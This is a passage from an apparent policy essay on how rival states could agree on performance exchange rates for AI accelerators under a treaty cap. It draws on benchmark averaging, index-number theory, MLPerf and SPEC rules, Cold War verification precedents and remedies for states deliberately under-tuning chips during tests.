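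| Average of the five ratios | Before | After | B's allowance, before | B's allowance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.25 million | 1.52 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.25 million | 1.98 million |
| Harmonic mean | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.25 million | 3.5 million |

The harmonic mean is the most accurate of the three for a known workload, but also the easiest to distort this way.

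Iqbal and John suggested lowering a machine's score for uneven results by dividing the geometric mean by 1 plus the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). That discourages companies from tuning for one program, but under a cap it would encourage them to, because a lower rate lets a state hold more chips. The coefficient for B's ratios of 0.4 and 1.2 is 0.71, so the adjusted rate would be 0.69 ÷ 1.71 = 0.41, and B could hold about 2.5 million chips. It would be better for a treaty to treat uneven results as a reason to repeat the tests.

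### SPEC's composite score and MLPerf's separate results

SPEC compares a system with a reference machine on each program, then combines the resulting ratios using the geometric mean. For CPU 2026, the current version, the reference machine is a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019. That server took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello, and another system took 2,956, so the other system's score on that program is 37,556 ÷ 2,956 = 12.7. The tester runs the suite three times and uses the median for each program, or runs it twice and uses the slower result. SPEC points out that a different reference machine would not change how any two systems compare.

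The companies on the committee compete with each other. SPEC (2026) lists AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia among its members, and also IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker. They have accepted a common formula, but none of them has to give up computers because of the score it gets.

SPEC divides its 52 benchmarks into four suites (integer speed, integer throughput, floating-point speed and floating-point throughput) and scores each suite separately. This grouping prevents one kind of program from dominating just because there are more benchmarks of that kind. In the running example, adding a second inference test on which B again scores 1.2 times A would raise the geometric mean from 0.69 to 0.83 and leave B with about 240,000 fewer chips. If the parties averaged the inference tests first and then combined the result with training, the rate would stay at 0.69.

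MLPerf publishes each result separately. MLCommons allows people to combine results from several tests if they describe their method, but they may not present the combined score as official or verified. Its messaging guidelines don't include a reason for this, but an official combined score would be hard to produce. It would need weights, and buyers with different workloads would want different ones. Companies may also enter only some of the tests, so many of the averages would have gaps.

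AMD's results from April 2026 show how much a missing test could change the combined rate. The MI355X's rate against the B200 was 0.97 on Llama 2 70B and 1.15 on GPT-OSS-120B, which gives a geometric mean of 1.06. If AMD had also entered the DeepSeek-R1 test and its chip had reached 0.60 there, the mean of all three would have been 0.87. A treaty would therefore have to require both sides to run every test.

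### The index-number problem

Economists face the same choice when they compare the output of two countries. Each chip in the example is like a country that produces two goods, training and inference. The price of a good corresponds to the chip time needed to produce one unit of it. A unit of training takes 0.01 seconds on A and 0.025 seconds on B.

Three standard indices compare B's output with A's:

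- **Laspeyres** = (B's output at A's prices) ÷ (A's output at A's prices)
- **Paasche** = (B's output at B's prices) ÷ (A's output at B's prices)
- **Fisher** = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

If each chip divides one second equally between the tasks, A produces 50 units of training and 25 of inference, and B produces 20 and 30. A would take 0.8 seconds to produce B's output and 1 second to produce its own, so the Laspeyres index is 0.80. B would take 1 second to produce its own output and 1.67 seconds to produce A's, so the Paasche index is 0.60. The Fisher index is 0.69.

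These are the arithmetic, harmonic and geometric means from the start of the section. With more than two tests, the Fisher index usually differs from the geometric mean, but often only slightly. If we add a third test on which B scores 1.2 times as high as A, and each test gets equal time, the Fisher index is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.83.

B's output looks larger at A's prices than at B's own, which economists call the Gerschenkron effect. This happens because countries tend to produce a lot of what they can make cheaply, and those goods cost more elsewhere. B is good at inference, for example, which is expensive on A.

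The effect grows when each side specializes. If A's owner uses 80% of its chip time for training and B's owner uses 80% for inference, the Laspeyres index rises to 1.04 and the Paasche index falls to 0.46. A's negotiators could then claim that B's chips are slightly better than their own, while B's negotiators could claim that B's chips are worth less than half as much as A's. B's allowance would be 0.96 million chips under the Laspeyres index and 2.17 million under the Paasche index. The Fisher index stays at 0.69, but only because the two states' time shares happen to mirror each other.

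### Comparing Soviet and American defence spending

During the Cold War, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compared Soviet and American military efforts by estimating what Soviet forces and weapons would have cost at American prices. In a declassified report, the CIA estimated the cost of Soviet programs in 1983 at $235 billion, about 15% more than the $204 billion for American ones.

A comparison in rubles could give a very different answer. Imagine that the United States has 2 million soldiers and 1,000 aircraft, and the Soviet Union has 4 million soldiers and 500 aircraft. A soldier costs $20,000 or 2,000 rubles a year, and an aircraft costs $20 million or 10 million rubles.

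| | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars | 60 billion | 90 billion | 1.50 |
| Cost in rubles | 14 billion | 13 billion | 0.93 |
| Fisher index | | | 1.18 |

These figures are invented, but the real comparison had the same problem. The Soviet Union relied on a large army of poorly paid conscripts, which looked very expensive when priced at American wages.

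The choice of prices also affected estimates of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts spending on the same forces at about 8% of gross national product (GNP) in ruble prices and 11% in dollar prices. The CIA also needed ruble-dollar conversion ratios to compare total Soviet and US output, according to its history *Watching the Bear*.

*Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, from GlobalSecurity.org, reports that some critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet defence budget by a factor of two in 1970 and perhaps three by 1979, while others thought it had exaggerated Soviet spending to support the Reagan administration's military build-up. The CIA's model covered more than 1,000 components by 1983, but the argument continued.

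Some critics also complained that the CIA treated Soviet goods as equal to American ones even though they were often worse. Accuracy targets would reduce this problem in a treaty on chips, because neither side would get credit for fast but inaccurate answers. The parties could also test the chips directly, whereas the CIA had to infer much of what it was pricing.

Analysts still face the pricing problem with Russia. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Russia's effective military spending is much larger than the official exchange rate suggests, because a ruble spent at home buys considerably more than its dollar equivalent buys abroad.

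### How the International Comparison Program agrees on a basket

The International Comparison Program, which the World Bank coordinates, compares prices and output across most of the world's countries. National statistical offices in each region agree on a list of products, rather than using any one country's basket of goods, and describe each product precisely, down to details such as quality and package size. Each office then collects prices for the listed products available in its country and marks the products that are typical of local spending. All regions also price the same shorter list of products, which links the regions to each other.

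The weights come from each country's spending in roughly 150 categories. The program compares countries two at a time, using both countries' weights, and then adjusts the results so that the rate between countries A and C equals the rate between A and B multiplied by the rate between B and C.

Two states could set up their workloads in a similar way. They would agree on a list of models, and each state would mark the ones typical of its own use and report how it divides its chip time among them. A Fisher index would use both states' shares of chip time. It would need the adjustment for consistency only if a third state joined, and a geometric mean with fixed weights wouldn't need it even then.

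A country that takes part in such a program may still not accept the result. China took part in the 2011 round, but its National Bureau of Statistics had reservations about the method and did not recognize the results for China as official statistics. A state under a cap would have more at stake and a reason to misreport its shares.

### One rate, separate rates or a range

A single rate lets a state gain by using its chips only for what they do best. At the geometric mean of 0.69, B may hold 1.44 million chips. If B uses them all for inference, where each is worth 1.2 of A's, it has the inference capacity of 1.73 million A-chips, 73% more than A could have with its whole fleet. If B used them all for training, it would have the capacity of only 0.58 million A-chips, so A has a similar advantage in training.

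The parties could avoid this by setting separate caps and rates for training and inference. Suppose each state may have the capacity of 500,000 A-chips for each. B may then hold 500,000 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 million chips for training and 500,000 ÷ 1.2 = 417,000 for inference. The total, 1.67 million, is the same as under the harmonic mean, because both calculations divide A's chips equally between the two tasks.

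| Rule | B's chips (million) | B's capacity if it only trains (million A-chips) | B's capacity if it only does inference (million A-chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate of 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Single rate of 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Single rate of 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| B's best rate, 1.2, for every chip | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Separate caps, with use enforced | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
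| Separate caps, without enforcement | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Separate rates work only if inspectors can tell what each chip is used for. If B secretly moved its training chips to inference, it would have the inference capacity of 2 million A-chips, the worst result in the table. Counting every chip at its best rate needs no such inspection, but B would get a third of A's training capacity and would be unlikely to agree. Separate rates therefore make the most sense for chips designed for one task, such as Huawei's 950PR for prefill, or for data centers where inspectors can monitor how chips are used.

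Even if the treaty uses a single rate, the parties should publish the separate rates alongside it. Readers can't tell from the 0.69 alone that B's chips, relative to A's, are three times as good at inference as at training.

The parties could also publish a range, which in the example might count B's chip as 0.60 to 0.80 of A's. A fleet below 1.25 million chips would clearly comply, one above 1.67 million would clearly violate the treaty, and one in between would lead to consultations. But B would probably build close to 1.67 million unless something discouraged it, such as more frequent inspections above 1.25 million.

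The parties could also set the range statistically by treating the models as a sample, as Mashey suggested. Suppose B's geometric mean is 0.70 and its ratios typically differ from that by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. With six tests, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.18. With 24 tests, it runs from 0.57 to 0.86. The calculation assumes a random sample, but two rival governments chose these models, so it gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty. Still, a rate based on six tests and quoted to two decimal places would look far more precise than it is. The weights of 0.9 and 0.3 in the US export formula APP had the same problem, since the bureau published them without the individual results behind them.

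### Replacing workloads without a sudden change in the rate

Workloads need replacing when benchmarks degrade, as well as when new kinds of model appear. In a 1995 newsgroup post, *gcc as benchmark?*, Mashey attributed this degradation to compiler writers' "frenzied efforts to crack them". Each replacement can move the exchange rate, as in the earlier example of swapping one model for another.

SPEC says there is no formula for converting CPU 2017 results into CPU 2026 results, and that the correlation in its own trials was far from perfect. Its fair-use rules, which Oracle reprints, generally forbid comparisons between major releases. MLCommons allows comparisons only between versions of a test that it has declared compatible. Buyers can manage without a conversion because they can look at new results for new computers, but a state that has built 1.44 million chips under the old rate can't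 disregard that rate when the tests change.

SPEC's retirement plan for its CPU 2017 benchmark suite included an overlap period. Anyone who wanted SPEC to publish a CPU 2017 result between 10 August and 2 November 2026 also had to submit a result from the new suite for the same configuration. SPEC wanted to fill its website with new results, and it let testers use different compilers and settings for the two suites. A treaty would need to be stricter and require the same chips and software for both sets of workloads.

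The parties could then use a chained index, as statistical offices do when they update the basket behind a price index:

chained rate = result on the new set × (old-set result ÷ new-set result in the overlap round).

Suppose the parties replace the training model, and B's chip does 0.3 times as much work as A's on the new model, compared with 0.4 on the old one. The geometric mean falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Multiplying the new score by a link factor of 0.69 ÷ 0.60 = 1.15 keeps the existing chip's rate at 0.69. If B later builds a chip that scores 0.90 on the new set, its chained rate is 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.04.

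Chaining preserves the old set's errors. If the new model represents current training better, B's chip is worth 0.60, and the link factor would overstate its value indefinitely. The parties could instead phase the factor out over three years, which would give both states time to adjust their plans. B's rate would go from 0.69 to 0.66, 0.63 and finally 0.60, and its allowance from 1.44 million chips to 1.51, 1.59 and 1.67 million.

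The link factor also depends on which chips the parties test. If B already had a newer chip that scored 0.90 on both sets, testing it would give a factor of 1.0 instead of 1.15. The treaty should specify in advance which chips to use in the overlap round, or weight them by the number each state owns.

Better software can also change the rate, as the inference results showed. In the six months to April 2026, NVIDIA reported these gains per GB300:

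| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 1.68 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 1.52 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 1.21 times |

The geometric mean of the four gains is 1.71. If a rival's chip had matched the GB300 on all four tests in 2025 and its software had not improved since, the chip's exchange rate would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.58. Under a cap of one million GB300s, the rival's allowance would have risen from 1 million chips to 1.71 million. Using the arithmetic mean of the rival's new ratios would give 1.64 million, and the harmonic mean 1.80 million. In this case, the date matters far more than the choice of mean.

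Testing the two sides at different times could cause an equally large error. If A tested GB300s in 2025 and B tested identical chips with the newer software six months later, each of B's chips would count as 1.71 of A's, and B could hold only 585,000. The parties should therefore test within the same few weeks, and every published rate should include the date, the version number of the workload set and a list of the software used on both sides.

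They might also wait before letting a new model affect the rate. DeepSeek-R1 first appeared in MLPerf in the 2025 round, so Nvidia and its partners had probably had little time to tune for it. Gains on older tests can be much smaller. NAND Research reports that Lambda, a cloud company, gained only 9% on Llama 3.1 8B when it updated the software on the same B200 server. If a new model counted only from its second round of tests, engineers on both sides could use the first round to find where their software was slow without affecting either state's allowance.

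## Running the tests between rival states

Companies enter MLPerf to sell chips, so they want the highest score the rules allow, while a state under a cap gains from a low score.

### Why both sides would hold back

Suppose B's accelerator does 0.8 times as much work as A's. If B's engineers reduce its speed by a fifth during the tests, the exchange rate comes out at 0.64. Under a cap equivalent to one million A-chips, B's allowance then rises from 1.25 million of its own chips to 1.56 million. The engineers only have to leave out a few fast kernels during the tests and restore them after the inspectors leave.

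A is also tempted to understate its chip's speed, since the rate is B's result divided by A's. If A hides a fifth of that speed, the rate becomes 1.0 and B loses 250,000 chips. If both sides hide a fifth, the errors cancel, but one side may be able to hide more than the other. Nvidia's GB300 became 2.77 times as fast on the DeepSeek-R1 server test in six months. A could have cut its score by 64% by entering the old software again, without writing any slow code.

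Changes like this also make cheating hard to prove. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v1.1 Results* (2021) reports that most systems gained 5–30% in five months and that some more than doubled their scores. A poor first result may just mean that the software is new.

A state would sometimes prefer its chips to score high. Suppose B wants to retire 100,000 old chips, which the treaty counts at 0.4 of an A-chip each, and replace them with a new model rated at 0.8. B may then build 50,000 new chips. If B can have the old chips retested first, and better software raises their rate to 0.5, it may build 62,500. The treaty can prevent this by crediting retired chips at their existing rate, which here is 0.4.

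Publishing the results would put some pressure on chip makers to do well, because their customers could see the scores. Huawei, for example, has claimed that its CloudMatrix 384 outperforms systems built from Nvidia's H100s, and a poor score in a published treaty test would undercut that claim. However, a government could compensate companies for lost sales or order them to hold back.

### What MLPerf's review would catch

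An MLPerf round takes about four weeks from submission to publication. The table lists MLCommons's rules for a round, and the last column shows how they would apply to a state that wants a low score.

| Step | What happens | Would it catch a result that is too low? |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Entrants upload code, settings, scripts and logs, so that others can reproduce their results | No, but reviewers get code to inspect |
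| Compliance tests | Entrants in the closed division run extra tests of some of the rules | No |
| Peer review, week 1 | Entrants can read everyone's code and results, and each must review at least one other entry | Possibly; a rival may notice code that wastes the chip's time |
| Audit, week 1 | Audit results are due on the same day as objections | Not if the auditor simply reruns the slow code |
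| Objections, weeks 1 and 2 | The objector cites the offending lines and the rule they break, and a review committee decides | No; slow code doesn't break a rule by itself |
| Revision, week 3 | Entrants fix their code, and may withdraw some or all of their results | No; a state could withdraw its fastest results |
| Publication, week 4 | Results and code become public | Only if someone later makes the chip run faster |
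| Later challenge | Members may object to a result if correcting it would lower it by more than 5% | No; the rule covers only results that are too high |

The review committee can exclude an entry it judges deceptive, by a two-thirds vote of the entrants. Exclusion would punish the company but leave a treaty without a rating for the chip.

MLPerf entrants vote even on objections to their own results. MLCommons calls this a "balance of interests", and it can work when a couple of dozen companies take part. With only two states, every disputed vote would be a tie. MLPerf breaks ties by asking chairs who have not entered the round to decide, or by using a random number generator if no such chair is available. Two governments would need an arbitrator they both trusted.

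The committee may also waive problems that change performance by less than 2%. If B's rate should be 0.8, an error of 2% amounts to about 25,500 chips under a cap of one million.

A treaty could keep the shared code and peer review but would have to reverse the rule on challenges. Either side could then reopen a rating if it showed that a chip ran more than, say, 5% faster than the official result. The treaty should also ban withdrawals.

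### China's departure from TOP500

Neither MLPerf nor TOP500 can compel anyone to take part, and China largely stopped submitting to TOP500. In November 2019, China had 228 systems on the list and the United States had 117, according to *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), a polemical article in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen. By November 2026, China had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

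The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* reports that China's Tianhe-2 overtook the leading American machine in 2013. In 2015, the US government banned Intel from selling chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, and in 2021 it blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputer centers.

In the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, an unnamed Chinese scientist said that Chinese submissions to TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* reports that Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of TOP500, said Chinese colleagues had told him they were not allowed to submit. Ling reported in the South China Morning Post that Dongarra also speculated that holding first place might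 provoke further US restrictions.

China kept building supercomputers. Elektroniktidningen credits two of them, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, with 1.3 exaflop/s each. Neither was on the November 2025 list, where that speed would have placed them third and fourth. China also publishes its own Top 100 list, but the 2023 edition included no exascale machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* (2023).

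In June 2026 China returned at the top of the TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports 2.198 exaflop/s for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and 1.809 for the best American machine. LineShine uses Chinese processors, so US export controls threaten it less, which may be part of the reason its operators submitted it. Another Chinese system, with Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators, joined the list in November, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

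*For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, notes that people sometimes treat the list as a measure of national technological strength. China took part when a high score brought prestige, and held back when one seemed likely to bring sanctions. A treaty test would offer little prestige, so it would have to be compulsory.

The parties could give untested chips an unfavorable default rating, such as the higher of their ratios for peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth. If that default were 0.9 for a chip that really does 0.8 of A's work, B would lose about 139,000 chips by avoiding the test. Each side would also want the other to promise not to use the results to design new export controls, but such a promise would be hard to enforce.

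### Counting the best result anyone has achieved

Recent research on verifying compute agreements helps only indirectly against under-tuning. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, studies technical enforcement, such as chip tracking and on-site inspections, for any type of accelerator. It does not address legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which matter a great deal for performance tests. Remedies for under-tuning therefore have to come mainly from benchmarking practice.

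One option is to rate each chip by the fastest valid result from any source, including customers, universities and the rival state. If B enters a result worth 0.64 and a foreign cloud company reaches 0.76 on the same workload, B's allowance falls from 1.56 million chips to 1.32 million.

This requires only a few chips, held by someone B doesn't control. It exposes few secrets, though the tester would have to share the code so both sides could repeat the run. A treaty would also need more open rules than MLPerf's. MLCommons treats results it hasn't reviewed as unverified, and only its members and test partners may submit results for review.

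B could evade the rule by keeping its newest chips at home and forbidding its engineers to publish fast code. This would probably work better for Huawei than for Nvidia, whose chips have many more users outside government control. The best published results would then be close to the true performance of A's chips but too low for B's, so the exchange rate would still favor B.

The outside tester must be able to obtain the chips legally. An American tester could need permission from both governments to work on Huawei hardware.

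### Letting the rival's engineers tune the chip

State A's engineers have an incentive to make B's chip look fast. Under the treaty, they could get sample chips, the compiler, full documentation and a few months to write their own versions of the workloads. The fastest valid version would count, whichever side wrote it. B's engineers would do the same for A's chip. This goes further than letting each side propose parallelism layouts, because the rival's engineers would also write kernels.

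It also exposes far more, because A's engineers would have to learn how B's chip moves data and schedules its work to write good kernels. That knowledge would help A's chip designers and perhaps its hackers. B would learn from A as well, because A would have to hand over its code to make the rating fair. Suppose B's best honest effort reaches 0.64 and A's code reaches 0.80. If A kept the code, the 0.80 rating would let B hold 1.25 million chips, but they would do the work of only 800,000 A-chips.

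Export law is a serious obstacle. US controls cover software and technical know-how as well as hardware, so Washington would probably have to license its engineers' help, and Beijing might have to license the documentation.

B could still withhold part of the documentation or supply chips with some features disabled. Inspectors should pick the samples themselves from working data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly requires the testing laboratory to choose the sample from each batch of H200s for export.

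### Drawing the settings at random

About a week before the deadline, MLPerf gives entrants in its inference tests the random seeds used to generate requests. Treaty parties could go further and draw the settings themselves at random on the morning of the test, as suggested earlier for prompt lengths and response speeds.

If B knows the test uses three settings, it can slow its chips at those three and run everything else at full speed. If the settings are drawn from a thousand combinations, B has to slow its chips at all of them. It would then need one complete version of its software for tests and another for real work, and more people would know about the deception.

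Random draws need no extra access, reveal no secrets and move nothing across a border. But they don't detect a chip that is slow at every setting. If B reduces the clock frequency by a fifth, the chip loses about a fifth of its arithmetic speed whatever settings the parties draw.

### Setting a minimum rating as a share of peak

The treaty could also assume that every chip delivers at least, say, 30% of its peak rate. Suppose a chip has 0.8 of the H100's peak rate and delivers 20% of its peak, while the H100 delivers 40%. The measured exchange rate is then 0.4, and the owner may hold 2.5 million of these chips under a cap of one million H100s. With the 30% floor, the exchange rate is 0.6 and the allowance falls to 1.67 million.

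*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to chips in use. It proposes that a verifier assume high utilization, so that a state can't gain unaccounted computing power by running its chips more efficiently than the verifier expects. It also notes that operators may have good reasons not to run them at full speed, such as giving users faster answers.

A floor would penalize a state whose chips really are inefficient. If the 20% in the example was accurate, the 1.67 million chips would do the work of only 667,000 H100s.

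The right floor also depends on the task. LineShine reached 80% of its peak on TOP500's Linpack test but only 0.8% on the HPCG test. Measuring against the roofline model's limit, which takes memory bandwidth into account, would help somewhat, but software makes a large difference there too. In SemiAnalysis's fastest-response tests of GLM-5 on B200s, the best 8-bit result was about a third of the theoretical limit, and the best result with ordinary software was 9% of it. A floor of 30% would have more than tripled the 9% result.

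The floor requires only a reliable figure for each chip's peak, which reveals little that buyers don't already know. A state might underreport that figure, so inspectors would have to check it on sample chips. They could do this inside the owner's country without needing an export licence.

### Comparing the tests with real use

A state can slow its chips during a test without losing anything. Suppose B's chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second in the test, and inspectors later find them producing 2,500 in a data center on the same model with similar settings. The test understated their speed by 20%. To hide this, B would have to slow its whole working fleet as well and lose the capacity it was trying to gain.

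Inspectors could also check whether B used its normal software in the tests. In MLPerf's category for research systems, entrants may identify a private program by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file. The parties could record the checksums of the test software and compare them with those of the software running in the data centers. Operators update their software often, so a mismatch would justify questions but wouldn't prove cheating.

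This remedy requires the most intrusive access. Inspectors would learn which models B runs and how heavily it uses them, and perhaps something about its customers. B's accelerators would not have to leave the country, but B would have to admit foreign measuring equipment.

The state could evade the comparison by declaring only part of its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the verifier reruns some of the declared work, adds up everything declared and compares the total with what the chips could have done. This accounting is difficult partly because chips sometimes repeat calculations in training to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵.

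An incorrect chip rating would also make the accounts wrong. If inspectors believe that B's chips do 0.64 of an A-chip's work when they really do 0.8, a fifth of their capacity is missing from the total. B could use that fifth for undeclared work while its chips appeared fully occupied.

Power meters would not reliably reveal hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much hidden work a power reading can rule out on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the hidden work could be 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format, because hidden work may use a faster format, such as 8-bit integers. A schedule designed to use the same total energy as honest work could hide at least 41%. When they let the verifier rerun the declared work and imposed the tightest restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. Rerunning the work requires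 B's code and data, which B may consider more sensitive than its chips.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once tried to settle a dispute over measurement by testing at each other's sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. American seismologists estimated the yield of Soviet explosions from seismic waves that reached stations outside the country. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

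magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction.

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of their energy through, so without the right correction, a Soviet explosion looked larger than it was. The Nevada formula had already given a yield of 300 kilotons for an American test in Alaska that was actually 80.

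In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted the need for a correction but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh blamed such accusations on a failure to account properly for the differences between the test sites (*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, 1987). A minimum chip rating that is too cautious could lead to similar accusations against an honest state.

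Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help resolve the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Their governments agreed to one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side measured both explosions with its own on-site equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

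The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the near end, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. In Nevada, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, the planned yield. American officials said the explosion had complied with the treaty.

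Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic data to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, very close to the on-site measurements (*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*). On the day of that explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988). Van der Vink and Paine, who criticized the US position, thought well-calibrated seismic stations could do about as well. They also argued that some officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a complete test ban. The US Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990.

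The experiment is a good precedent for letting rivals bring their own instruments to sensitive sites. It is a weaker precedent for the tests themselves, because a bomb's yield is fixed once it explodes, while an accelerator's speed depends on its software. Even if both sides' instruments agree on that speed, the owner can raise it the next day by loading a different program.

The hosts also had little to gain from a small explosion in 1988, since its yield didn't determine how many bombs they could own. Chips are easier to test in one respect, because the parties can run the same accelerator many times and try different software, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

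### Who hosts and operates the tests

Current US rules make it difficult to ship chips to a common laboratory, even though that would look fair. The Bureau of Industry and Security's case-by-case policy for China excludes chips with 6,500 GB/s or more of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 has about 8,000 GB/s, so the bureau would apply a presumption of denial to a licence application. The same presumption applies to exports to organizations headquartered in China, wherever they operate, so a Chinese-run laboratory in a neutral country wouldn't solve the problem.

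The bureau's testing scheme isn't neutral either. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and be free of Chinese control. China could reasonably refuse to let such a laboratory rate its chips.

It would be simpler for each side to test its own chips at home while the other observes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, at least at first. The visiting inspectors would choose the machines, and the host's engineers would operate them.

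The visitors should do the timing. In MLPerf's network division for inference, a separate machine sends requests to the system under test over a network. In a treaty test, the visitors could bring that machine, draw the settings and time the answers without seeing the host's software. If the parties also adopted rival tuning, they would hold a second session to run the visitors' code on the same chips.

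Both sides could also run the same workload on a chip they both own, as seismologists use an explosion of known yield to calibrate a site. The H200 is a candidate if the United States licenses its export and China allows its import. If identical H200s and software in B's data center reached only 95% of the result in A's, the parties would look for a difference in power limits, cooling or timing. Matching H200 results would show that the two test sites were comparable, though B could still be running slow software on its own accelerators.
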